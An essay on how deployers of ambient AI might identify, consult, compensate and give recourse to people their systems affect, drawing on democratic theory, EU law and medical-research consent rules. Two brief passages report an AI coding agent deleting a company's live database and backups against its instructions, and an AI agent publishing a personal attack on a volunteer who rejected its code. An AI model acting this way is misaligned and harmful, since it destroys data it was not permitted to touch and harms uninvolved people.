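# Consent and contestability for people affected by AI they do not use

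## What ambient AI is and whom it reaches

Ambient AI is artificial intelligence that affects people through their workplace, surroundings or nearby infrastructure, without their choosing or operating it. Examples include software that scores a warehouse worker's pace and a street camera that compares passing faces with a police list. The term also covers the physical facilities that AI depends on, such as a data centre whose generators affect air quality in the next neighbourhood. Each has a deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and is responsible for that use.

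Researchers who build sensing systems use the word more narrowly. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study of care technology for older people living at home, describes ambient technologies as computing devices in everyday settings that sense and collect information in the background, with little or no direct input from people. This definition depends on how a device gets its data rather than on who chose it, as the wider one does, so the same device can fit both definitions for one person in a flat and only the narrower one for another. An older woman who has motion sensors installed to raise an alert if her habits change is the user of that system, even if she rarely touches it. The paid caregiver who works in front of the same sensors each morning is a non-user, someone whom an AI system affects but who neither operates it nor asked for its service.

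A person can handle an AI system's equipment without being its user. A warehouse picker may hold a scanner for a whole shift, but the employer chose the scoring software behind it, reads the scores and can turn the software off.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) uses the related term "secondary stakeholder" for people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. Its examples include Hollywood writers and the volunteer moderators of Reddit forums. Many non-users fit that description, but a man filmed on the pavement may not, since he need not influence any AI system.

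### Four positions a non-user can be in

The monitored worker is the most familiar example of someone affected by AI they do not use. In a December 2023 decision, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, described how Amazon's French warehouses used scanner records to measure each worker. One measure counted any gap of ten minutes or more between scans as idle time. Another flagged any item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. These measures used simple thresholds without machine learning, but a worker scored by a trained model is in the same position.

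People can be subject to an AI system just by walking down a street. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was travelling through London Bridge when the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras misidentified him as his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him, as the law firm CMS recounts in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers threatened him with arrest although he had shown them several identity documents. This is a campaigner's account, since the group's director, Silkie Carlo, joined Thompson in challenging the force's facial recognition policy in the High Court. They lost the case, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), on 21 April 2026.

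AI infrastructure can affect people who live near it even if they appear in none of its data. In south Memphis, Tennessee, residents are in dispute with xAI over nearby gas turbines that the company brought in to power a data centre. Such a plant produces fumes and noise regardless of whose information its computers hold.

In the last position, somebody else's AI agent changes a third party's affairs. An AI agent is a program that acts for its user, such as by searching files, running commands or contacting outside services. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours before PocketOS recovered its data. By the founder's account in Live Science's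 *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Those drivers had contracts with the rental firms, which had contracts with PocketOS, which had a contract with the agent's supplier. The drivers had probably never heard of PocketOS or the supplier.

### Decision subjects and bystanders

A second distinction applies across the four positions. A decision subject is a non-user about whom a system produces an individual decision or score. Thompson and the picker recorded as idle for ten minutes are both decision subjects.

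A bystander is a non-user who shares a space or a resource with an AI system that is serving someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a person who acts in the same environment as an AI assistant but whom the assistant is not there to help. One of its examples is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so the rest of the team struggles to arrange its own work. Another is a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way. Both can happen without ill intent. The scheduling assistant may have only a list of free rooms and no information about the colleagues.

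In practice, the picker can point to a dated warning that a manager could withdraw, while the colleague who can never find a room can point only to forty small bookings, each of them reasonable. Much of the existing law suits the picker better. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for example, concerns decisions about an individual and is of little use to a whole team or street.

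The distinction between decision subjects and bystanders is not always clear. A facial recognition camera compares every face it captures with a watchlist, so strictly speaking, everyone who walks past is briefly a decision subject. Nearly all of them get the result "no match" and never learn of it, so they experience the event as bystanders. Only a person whom an officer stops finds out that there was a decision.

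### What a deployer might offer them

Consent is permission that a person gives voluntarily, with adequate information, and while able to refuse. Ajmani and colleagues arrange the first steps of meaningful participation as rungs of a ladder, with being informed below consenting, because people cannot truly consent to something they do not understand. They define an informed person as someone with enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part, so making a document available is not sufficient by itself.

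Notice means telling affected people that a system is in use, what it does to them and what they can do about it. A sign with a picture of a camera provides only the first of these. Notice also doesn't require a response, so someone who reads a complete notice and objects to all of it is still subject to the system.

Recourse is a way for a person to have an outcome reviewed or corrected, or to be compensated for it. It begins after something has gone wrong and deals only with that problem.

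Contestability is broader than recourse, and it is a property of both the system and its operator. A system is contestable if affected people can challenge an outcome, the design that produced it, or the decision to use the system at all. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), which builds on work by the legal scholar Marco Almada, names two requirements: access to the information a challenge depends on, and a channel for requesting an intervention. An explanation alone meets only the first. Almada also wants people to be able to question assumptions and design choices while a system is still being developed, before it has produced an outcome to appeal. For the picker, getting a mistaken warning removed would be recourse. Getting someone with authority to reconsider whether ten minutes is a sensible threshold requires contestability, because the picker would be objecting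 to the rule itself, even if it had been applied correctly.

Representation gives affected people a share in deciding whether and how a system is used, either in person or through delegates. Consultation, in which a deployer collects people's opinions and then decides alone, may be useful but does not give them that share.

### Why accepted terms do not reach these people

People consent to most consumer software by accepting its terms before they use it. The click records their permission, the terms set out what each side owes the other, and anyone who dislikes the terms can close the app. This consent is weak even for users, since few read what they accept. Most of these arrangements are missing for people who are affected by software they don't use.

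People affected by AI they do not use usually have no contract with the deployer, so it has no occasion to show them terms. Developers tend to inform the people they deal with directly, and Ajmani and colleagues point out that developers have little direct contact with secondary stakeholders. Monitored workers do have an employment contract, but they may have signed it years before the software was introduced. Sometimes the deployer is not publicly known. In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. When the volunteer wrote The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* about a week later, no one had come forward as the agent's operator, though someone did afterwards.

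Leaving is often impossible or far too burdensome. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which deals with automated decision systems, describes people who need a good or service from a sole provider that uses such a system. They can accept the system or go without, and going without is more than anyone could reasonably ask of them. Workers can resign and residents can move house. A pedestrian can take another street, but only if a sign warns them before they enter.

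Many non-users do not know that there is anything to refuse. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* notes that people often cannot tell when or how automated decision systems are in use, and nobody can consent to a system they are unaware of. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is mostly about the people whose data goes into training AI models, observes that even developers often cannot fully explain why an advanced model produced a particular output. Deployers who want to explain an output to the people it affects may therefore be unable to do so fully.

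The Metropolitan Police ran fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the force's own figures: over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. People can accept or refuse terms individually, but a camera over a pavement would have to recognise those who had refused before it could leave them out. Air and traffic are even harder to divide by individual consent, since a household cannot opt out of the fumes on its street while its neighbours opt in.

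### A parcel depot

The depot in this example and its figures are invented. It has 400 workers, and a system scores their work and issues 1,000 warnings a year, an average of 2.5 per worker. The depot also runs 60 vans with cameras in a district of 30,000 residents, and a routing program decides which streets the vans use.

A worker who receives a warning is a decision subject. Passers-by whom the vans film are bystanders until someone uses the footage to identify one of them and act on it. The residents are bystanders too, because they share the streets with a program that serves the depot and its customers. There are 75 residents for every worker, but the effect on each resident is likely to be much smaller than the effect of a warning on the worker who receives it. No AI agent acts on outsiders at this depot, so nobody there is in the position of the rental firm's customers.

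The same person can be affected in several ways. A picker may live on a street that the program favours, walk past the vans on the way to work, and have a parcel on one of them. The terms they accepted when ordering the parcel do not cover the warning, the footage or the other vans on their street.

The depot's managers, like any deployer whose system reaches people who never chose it, have to work out what the depot owes each of these people and how an outsider could tell whether they had received it. The order of the work matters because the early steps determine the purpose of the later ones. The managers first have to find out whom their systems affect, and then ask whether any of those people are in a position to consent. Where consent isn't possible, they have to choose between notice, recourse and representation, and any notice they give has to be one that people can act on. They can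 then test the warnings against Article 22, set up a way to challenge decisions and check that it works.

Workplaces and disputes over where to build infrastructure each have their own rules and institutions, so each needs separate treatment. Two further steps concern how a system is made. One is to give affected people a part in its design and deployment, and the other is to build their interests into its objective, the quantity or set of instructions that it is trained or told to pursue. For a new system, both steps should come before launch. The depot's systems are already running, so its managers would have to reopen choices that they or their suppliers have made.

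## Finding out who is affected

The managers of the parcel depot have a list of the workers their software scores, because payroll keeps one, but they have no list of the people whose streets the vans use and no operational reason to make one. Most deployers can probably name only the people they already deal with. If they start by asking what they owe, they will consider only those people. To make a fuller list, they need a test for who belongs on it.

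### The all-affected principle

The best-known test is the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval. The usual modern wording comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

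Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also gave reasons to be wary of it. Three people in one city may have different stakes in its schools and its zoning, so each decision would seem to need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America told Dahl, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because of what US politics did to their country.

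Dahl was writing about governments. In *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Fung (2013) extends the principle to companies, public agencies and charities, partly because an employer's power over workers can threaten their freedom as much as a law can. Without that extension, the principle would not apply to a parcel depot.

### Who decides who is affected

Suppose the depot let residents vote on the van routes. Somebody would first have to decide which streets could take part. The depot could hold a vote on that too, but somebody would then have to decide who could vote in it, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that people cannot democratically decide who belongs to the voting group, because every vote requires a group that has already been chosen.

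Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates the problem with Stockholm's local referendum on congestion charges, in which only city residents could vote. Many people argued that suburban residents who regularly commuted into the centre should have had a vote too. Arrhenius thinks Whelan's conclusion is too gloomy. Voting is a method for making decisions, and no method can by itself determine when and among whom it should be used. But democracy can also be an ideal about the fair distribution of power, and people can use an ideal to identify the right group without a prior vote. Arrhenius proposes the all-affected principle for this purpose.

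The principle is circular in a way that Robert Goodin set out in a 2007 paper, to which much of the later literature responds. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who decides. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only the people actually affected may decide, then A alone is entitled to decide if the first option is chosen, and B alone if the second is, so nobody can tell who is entitled to decide until the decision has been made. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he restates this as the most defensible version of the principle.

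This is useful even to someone who never intends to hold a vote. If the depot's managers list only the streets the vans use today, they will leave out the streets that would get the traffic if residents of the current route complained and won. The list has to cover the options the managers might choose as well as the one they have chosen.

To stop the regress, the managers will have to write the first list themselves. Nobody elected them to do this, but they can make the list easy to correct. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) describes a radical response in which excluded people may always challenge the boundary, and objects that a democracy needs a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions over time. That is a good objection for electorates, but it has much less force against a list of affected people, because the managers can add to it every week.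 They could publish a draft, give their reasons for leaving a group out, and let people add themselves.

### If nearly everyone is affected

Goodin's version of the principle includes almost the whole world. Any money or time that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so everyone has some potential interest in every decision. Goodin accepted the result, which the 2007 paper describes as "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle because it seemed to show where boundaries should go, but on this reading it doesn't justify any.

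Goodin also argued that including too many people does no harm, because if people vote only on their interests, those with no stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people voting together with a million unaffected ones. The thousand keep control only if the million split evenly, but real people vote on trivial or mistaken interests and old prejudices. At the depot, residents would outnumber workers 75 to one in a vote on how strictly the software should score work, and many of those residents would like their parcels sooner.

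Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system. They also report criticism that one design method, by including everyone a system could indirectly affect, may draw attention away from marginalised people within that broad group.

Fung argues that people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if it makes decisions that "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. A school board in Sacramento does not regularly affect people in Massachusetts, so they should have no say in its decisions. Because the test applies only to organisations, it also avoids a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In his example, four men propose to one woman, and her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it.

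Fung's threshold also allows membership to change. If one town builds power plants that send toxins into the next, the neighbours gain a claim. A deployer therefore needs to revisit the list whenever the system changes. A software update that moves the vans to different streets changes who is above the threshold, even if the depot's managers never decided anything about those streets.

Another reply is to give people influence in proportion to their stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who favours it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With one vote each, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses on the question they care about most. If votes are weighted by stake, each person has more than half the weight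 on their own proposal, and all three pass.

One worry is that rich people would collect the most votes because they have property and investments in many places. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake does not measure the strength of an interest. A small group of poor people who may lose a site central to their way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

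Measurement is a harder problem for a deployer. To set exact weights, someone has to establish how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important each one is to that person, and how much the decision affects it. At the depot, that would be a manager with a stake in the answer. The managers could defend little more than a rough ranking of groups, open to correction.

### Counting only those subject to a decision

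The main alternative to the all-affected principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision, meaning that it binds them or that someone can force them to comply. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) starts from the premise that coercion always places one person under another's will, even if that person still has plenty of good options. A democratic state therefore has to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a say in how a border is run. Abizadeh says this argument works without the all-affected principle, but does not reject that principle.

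Miller thinks subjection is generally the better test for who gets a vote. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee consider them properly, and Miller thinks an affected interest usually entitles a person only to that. He allows that the subjection test is sometimes too narrow. A residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings coerces no one, yet a person who lives there should surely be able to take part.

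The two tests may be more similar than they look. Arrhenius treats subjection as one version of the all-affected principle, in which only legal effects count. Subjection can also include just as many people, since anyone in the world would be liable to prosecution if they broke the law in South Africa. Miller replies that such hypothetical liability doesn't shape a person's life in the way that matters.

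Police facial recognition fits the subjection test well, because officers can stop the people the cameras pick out. The depot's workers fit it loosely, since an employer can discipline and dismiss them but lacks a state's powers. The residents don't fit it at all. If Miller is right, they may have no claim to vote on van routes, but they can still expect the depot's managers to consider their interests, which the managers can't do without identifying them. The wider principle is therefore better for drawing up the list, whichever test later decides who gets a vote. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of this principle as a "tripwire" that calls for an investigation when a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it.

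### What European law requires

The GDPR, whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), forces part of this work on many deployers. Under Article 35, a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article names three cases in particular:

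- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public

The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. Those measures must take account of the rights and legitimate interests of data subjects (the people the data is about) "and other persons concerned", so the controller may not ignore people just because the data is not about them.

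Article 35(9) of the GDPR imposes a narrower duty to consult. The controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to the security of the processing. This duty does not cover people who appear in no data. Under European regulators' guidelines, a controller that decides not to seek views should record its reasons. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) highlights them in the text. A deployer should therefore check the current wording before relying on it.

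Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk AI systems, once the Act's duties for such systems apply. The deployer must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context, whether or not the system holds data about them. It must also describe the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, which supervises such systems.

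This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to most private employers, even though the Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. It also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as those that manage road traffic or the electricity supply. Article 27 does not oblige deployers to consult the groups they have listed. An introductory recital suggests only that deployers could involve representatives of those groups where appropriate.

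An ordinary parcel company would therefore probably need an Article 35 assessment for its scoring software, and perhaps another for its van cameras, but no Article 27 assessment for either. Article 27 does not cover systems like the routing program.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often deployers consult anyone, because the GDPR does not require deployers to publish their assessments. The 2025 study by Ajmani and colleagues draws on interviews with three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, too few to estimate how often consultation happens. Interviewees also had to have worked on AI, campaigned about it or contributed data to it in the previous two years, so someone who simply lived on a van route would not have qualified.

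An older survey from outside AI suggests that organisations do not always answer to the people they believe they should. Fung reports that researchers at Syracuse University asked leaders of international aid organisations to whom they should be accountable and to whom they actually were. The leaders said they should be accountable to aid recipients, among others, but that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members.

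### Mapping the depot

Suppose 2,000 of the district's 30,000 residents live on the streets that the routing program uses most. The managers could begin with a table like this one.

| Group | Size of stake | Probability of harm | Reversibility | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 workers | Large: pay and job | High: 1,000 warnings a year | A manager can withdraw a warning; a lost job is harder to restore | Can resign, but lose the wage |
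| Passers-by whom the vans film | Small for most, large for anyone identified | Low | The depot can delete footage but not undo its use | Poor: they don't know where the vans will be |
| 2,000 residents on the busiest van streets | Moderate: noise, fumes and road danger | High for noise, low for injury | Routes can change overnight; an injury may be permanent | Would have to move house |
| 28,000 other residents | Small at present | Low unless the routes change | As for the busiest streets | As for the busiest streets |

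Adding the four ratings into a single score would be a mistake, because a rare permanent injury could then score the same as a frequent minor nuisance. The managers' ratings are also guesses until people in each group have had a chance to correct them.

Distance from the depot is a poor substitute for this exercise. Goodin's opening chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) argues that living nearby only ever mattered as a sign of how often people's actions affect one another, across how many matters, how deeply and how certainly. A family beside the depot may hear little if the vans leave by the other gate, while a street three kilometres away takes most of the traffic. Frequency is easy to underrate. One passing van is trivial, but if 40 of the 60 vans use a street both leaving and returning, residents hear vans pass 80 times a day.

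Suppose the managers had worked only from the personal data in their systems. The scanner records would have led them to the workers, the footage to the passers-by, and the delivery addresses to the customers. The routing program uses addresses, road speeds and van positions, so its data would not have led them to the 2,000 people on the busiest streets. The managers would still have found some of these people as customers or in the footage, but they might have asked them only about late parcels or privacy and heard nothing about the traffic.

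Even the fuller table lists only people in the district. Balayn and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Stem to Stern* that research on contesting AI has concentrated on a system's design and outputs and paid little attention to harm further up the supply chain, such as poor working conditions or environmental damage. They cite protests against data centres in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands. People may also live beside the computers that run the depot's software, and the managers can ask their supplier where those computers are. Until they get an answer, the table should include a row for these neighbours with its cells left blank.

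## When consent can be asked for, and what can replace it

Only a few of the people on the depot managers' list of those affected could give meaningful permission. The managers could ask everyone on the list to sign, but most of the signatures would mislead anyone who relied on them later.

### Four conditions

Medical researchers have detailed rules on consent, and one kind of study they run, the cluster randomised trial, resembles ambient AI quite closely. Researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards, to one treatment or another, so a person in the group may be unable to avoid the treatment. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives guidance for such trials. It states that a valid choice must be sufficiently informed, voluntary and considered. The person also needs a real option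 to refuse, and research subjects can normally change their minds later.

A deployer can do more about information than about the other requirements for consent. The depot could tell its 400 workers what the scoring is for, what it puts at risk and what the alternatives are. It can tell a passer-by very little in the two seconds a van takes to go past, and two seconds is too short to consider a decision. Information also goes out of date. A worker who agreed to the scoring software in January did not agree to the stricter threshold that came with an update in June.

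Consent is not voluntary when the person asking has power over the person answering. The depot has this power over its workers because it pays their wages. European data protection law gives an employee's consent little weight because employers hold this kind of power.

People can be unable to refuse even when nobody pressures them. Residents of the streets with the most van traffic don't owe the depot anything or fear it, but no single household can opt out of the traffic on its street.

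Consent is hardest to withdraw when a system learns from people's data or leaves lasting traces. A worker might get the scoring switched off, but earlier scans may have shaped the pace the software sets for everyone. The depot can delete footage of a passer-by only if someone can find that person in it, and no one can undo a resident's past exposure to fumes.

### One person's no and another person's yes

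Suppose the managers wanted the agreement of all 2,000 residents on the busiest streets, and each resident had a 99.9% chance of saying yes, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%. For the whole district of 30,000, it is practically zero. The last person to agree could also demand almost any payment.

A veto preserves the existing arrangement, so it protects people less than it seems to. If one household could keep vans off its street, the vans would use another street, where residents may have had no veto when the traffic arrived.

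One person's consent can also harm people who did not give theirs. A person who gives an AI agent access to an inbox exposes everyone who has written to it. If 300 of the depot's workers agreed to be scored, managers would judge the other 100 against the average from the 300's scans, and those 100 would look as if they had something to hide.

*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version of the problem, a dengue trial in which researchers release mosquitoes. People who give regular blood samples have all the protections of research participants, but their neighbours, who live among the same mosquitoes, don't count as participants. The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman calls such people "research bystanders" and argues that they deserve protection, but few guidelines mention them.

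A leader cannot consent for everyone in a community. Weijer and colleagues point out that proxy consent is normally for people who can't decide for themselves, and that the proxy has to know their values well. A school principal or a mayor meets neither condition. They may have the authority to allow a trial in the school or town, but their permission does not replace individual consent where it is required.

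### Tacit and hypothetical consent

Governments rule many people who never agreed to it. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that these people consent tacitly, because anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws while there. For Locke, even "travelling freely on the highway" was enough. By extension, a pedestrian would agree to whatever the law allows on the road.

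David Hume argued in a 1748 essay that people can consent to something only if they believe it depends on their choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave the country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on the ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would have to leap into the ocean to get off.

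Hume's reply depends on how hard it is to leave, so it does not defeat every claim of tacit consent. If a shop has a clear sign about face recognition on its door, and an equally good shop across the road does not use it, walking in looks something like agreement. Most ambient systems give people neither clear notice nor an equally good alternative.

Another substitute is the claim that people would have agreed if asked. Ronald Dworkin attacked this in *The Original Position* (1973), a review of John Rawls's theory of justice, which rests on principles that people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, "is no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more. A buyer has no right to demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that the owner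 would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin allowed that imagining an agreement can draw attention to good reasons for an arrangement. But then those reasons justify the arrangement, rather than the imagined agreement, and a deployer who has them should state them and let people dispute them. The claim that residents would surely accept a system is weaker when they live nearby and the deployer could ask them.

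### Justifying a risk to each person

Some philosophers drop consent and ask whether the deployer can justify the risk. Requiring consent is difficult because practically everything people do puts someone else at some risk. If everyone had a right not to be exposed to risk, nobody could drive, cook or keep a dog, which Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call the problem of paralysis in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012).

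The obvious alternative, allowing whatever does more good than harm in total, lets a large enough gain to some people justify any harm to another. *Risk Ethics* notes that it also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for your own benefit and imposing the same risk on someone else for your benefit. At the depot, the residents are mostly complaining that they have been put at risk for someone else's benefit.

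Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, is meant to avoid both problems. Contractualists judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it, and they do not let small gains to many people add up to outweigh one person's serious loss. They disagree about when to make this comparison. Suppose the depot's vans will kill one resident of the district every ten years, and everyone will get parcels a day earlier.

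The ex ante view is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die. Spread evenly over 30,000 people, the risk is 1 in 300,000 a year for each of them, which many would accept for the convenience. The ex post view is based on what actually happens to people. One person's death is a far greater loss than anyone else's late parcel would be, so the vans would have to stop, as would most road traffic.

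*The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view as a viable option but accepts that it must answer the objection that it forbids too many valuable activities. Critics of the ex ante view reasonably object that it seems to make a risk's justification depend on ignorance of who will be harmed. If the managers learned that the victim would be a particular blind man who crosses at the depot gate every morning, the risk would become unjustifiable, so a deployer might do better not to find out.

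The ex ante view is still stricter than deployers may assume, because it depends on each person's prospects, not the average. If the whole risk fell on the 2,000 residents of the busiest streets, each would face a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, fifteen times the district average, in return for the same early parcels. Managers could not justify the vans to these residents by quoting the average.

Endörfer argues that compensation is likely to matter a great deal in any compromise between banning a very beneficial activity and allowing it. But *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with two ways to rescue a right against risk: a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and a duty to compensate for every infringement. Compensation is still the easiest part for a deployer to arrange in advance. It also gives something to the person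 who is harmed, who is not helped by the risk having been low.

### Research without individual consent

Medical researchers developed procedures for handling consent while philosophers still disagreed about it. Weijer and colleagues let a research ethics committee waive consent if the researcher demonstrates that the study is not feasible without the waiver and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. If people can consent to part of a study, such as data collection, the researcher should still ask for their consent to that part. Leaflets and posters are a courtesy and do not count as consent.

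A typical case is a Canadian trial that promoted organ donor registration in family doctors' waiting rooms. *Promoting deceased organ and tissue donation registration in family physician waiting rooms* reports that the trial received consent waivers because its materials posed little or no risk, it collected no identifiable private information, and it reached everyone in the room.

The procedure works less well outside such easy cases. Zhang, Nicholls and colleagues (2021), in *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, checked 1,988 published trials. In 165 of them, researchers reported going without consent for at least one part, but they gave a reason in only 76. They cited minimal risk in 22 trials and infeasibility in 10. In another 22, they said that the treatments were standard care or followed current guidelines, which international guidance does not accept as a justification. The committees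 may have seen better arguments than the journals printed, but readers often could not tell why researchers had not asked patients for consent.

The two conditions are easy to apply to an AI system. Scoring at the depot meets neither, since the managers can easily reach 400 employees and dismissal is not a minimal risk. The van cameras meet the feasibility condition, but their risk depends on how long the depot keeps the footage and who can search it. Most AI deployers do not answer to an independent committee that could refuse them. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* adds that the Ottawa guidance fits poorly when a programme will go ahead whatever the researchers do. Most AI systems are in that position by the time anyone studies them.

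A second procedure covers much greater risks. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives the text of 21 CFR 50.24, a US rule from 1996 for trials on patients who may be unconscious and dying. An institutional review board, the American form of ethics committee, decides, and a physician with no other part in the trial must concur. They have to find that:

- the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory
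- the patients stand to benefit directly
- nobody can get consent in time
- the trial could not practicably go ahead otherwise

The researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, publish its plans and risks beforehand and its results afterwards, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must also try to reach a relative while that person can still object. The researchers must tell patients who recover, as soon as possible, that they were enrolled in a trial and can leave it without penalty.

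Such research can be worth doing. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* (Kim, Schauer and Ciolino, 2025) describes a trial in which 27 ambulance agencies compared two tubes for keeping the airway open after cardiac arrest. More patients survived for 72 hours when paramedics tried the simpler tube first.

*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collects the surveys that researchers had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as evidence of community consultation. Of the 42,448 people surveyed, not all of whom answered every question, 86.5% accepted an emergency trial without consent in their community, and 73.0% were willing to be in it themselves. Only 58.4% approved of research without consent in principle. Because more than a quarter did not say they were willing to take part, a trial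 that most of the community accepts may still enroll an unconscious patient who would not have agreed.

The people most likely to end up in the trials were underrepresented in the surveys. African Americans made up 29.3% of the US participants whose race was known but 16.7% of the US survey respondents, and men made up 65.6% of participants but 42.9% of respondents. Survey groups with more African American or male respondents approved less, so the surveys probably overstated support among the people most likely to be enrolled. The FDA has never specified how much approval is enough, and *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* points out that researchers don't have to show that their consultation succeeded.

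### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent leaves the decision to the affected people as a group, whereas both medical procedures leave it to experts. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain this consent before approving projects that affect their lands. No outside test like minimal risk applies, so a people may refuse for religious reasons or because it does not trust the company.

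The Declaration is not a binding treaty, and governments dispute whether a duty to consult "in order to obtain" consent amounts to a veto. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory, the state must actually obtain consent. Evidence of how this works comes mostly from individual disputes. In one, in 2013, India's Supreme Court applied domestic forest law and asked village assemblies to consider a proposed bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills. All twelve that met rejected it, and the environment ministry then refused permission.

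For a data centre on Indigenous land, the procedure applies as it stands. It is harder to apply in an ordinary city district, because the right belongs to peoples with a claim to self-determination and a history of losing land to outsiders. Pedestrians have no institution of their own except the local government, which also represents the people who want the service. Even when a well-organised community agrees to a project, the project will affect some members who voted against it. But the timing of the procedure applies fully in a city, because a deployer that asks a district before signing the contracts can still accept a refusal.

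### Driverless cars

People crossing in front of a driverless car can't agree to the risk beforehand, as its passengers can. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collects public comments from San Francisco, including one that reads "We did not consent to this" and others that describe residents as guinea pigs or lab rats.

Driverless cars have a very good safety record. Waymo, which has the largest record of driverless miles, analysed more than 270 million of them through June 2026 in five US metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An earlier Waymo analysis, of 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found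 an 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

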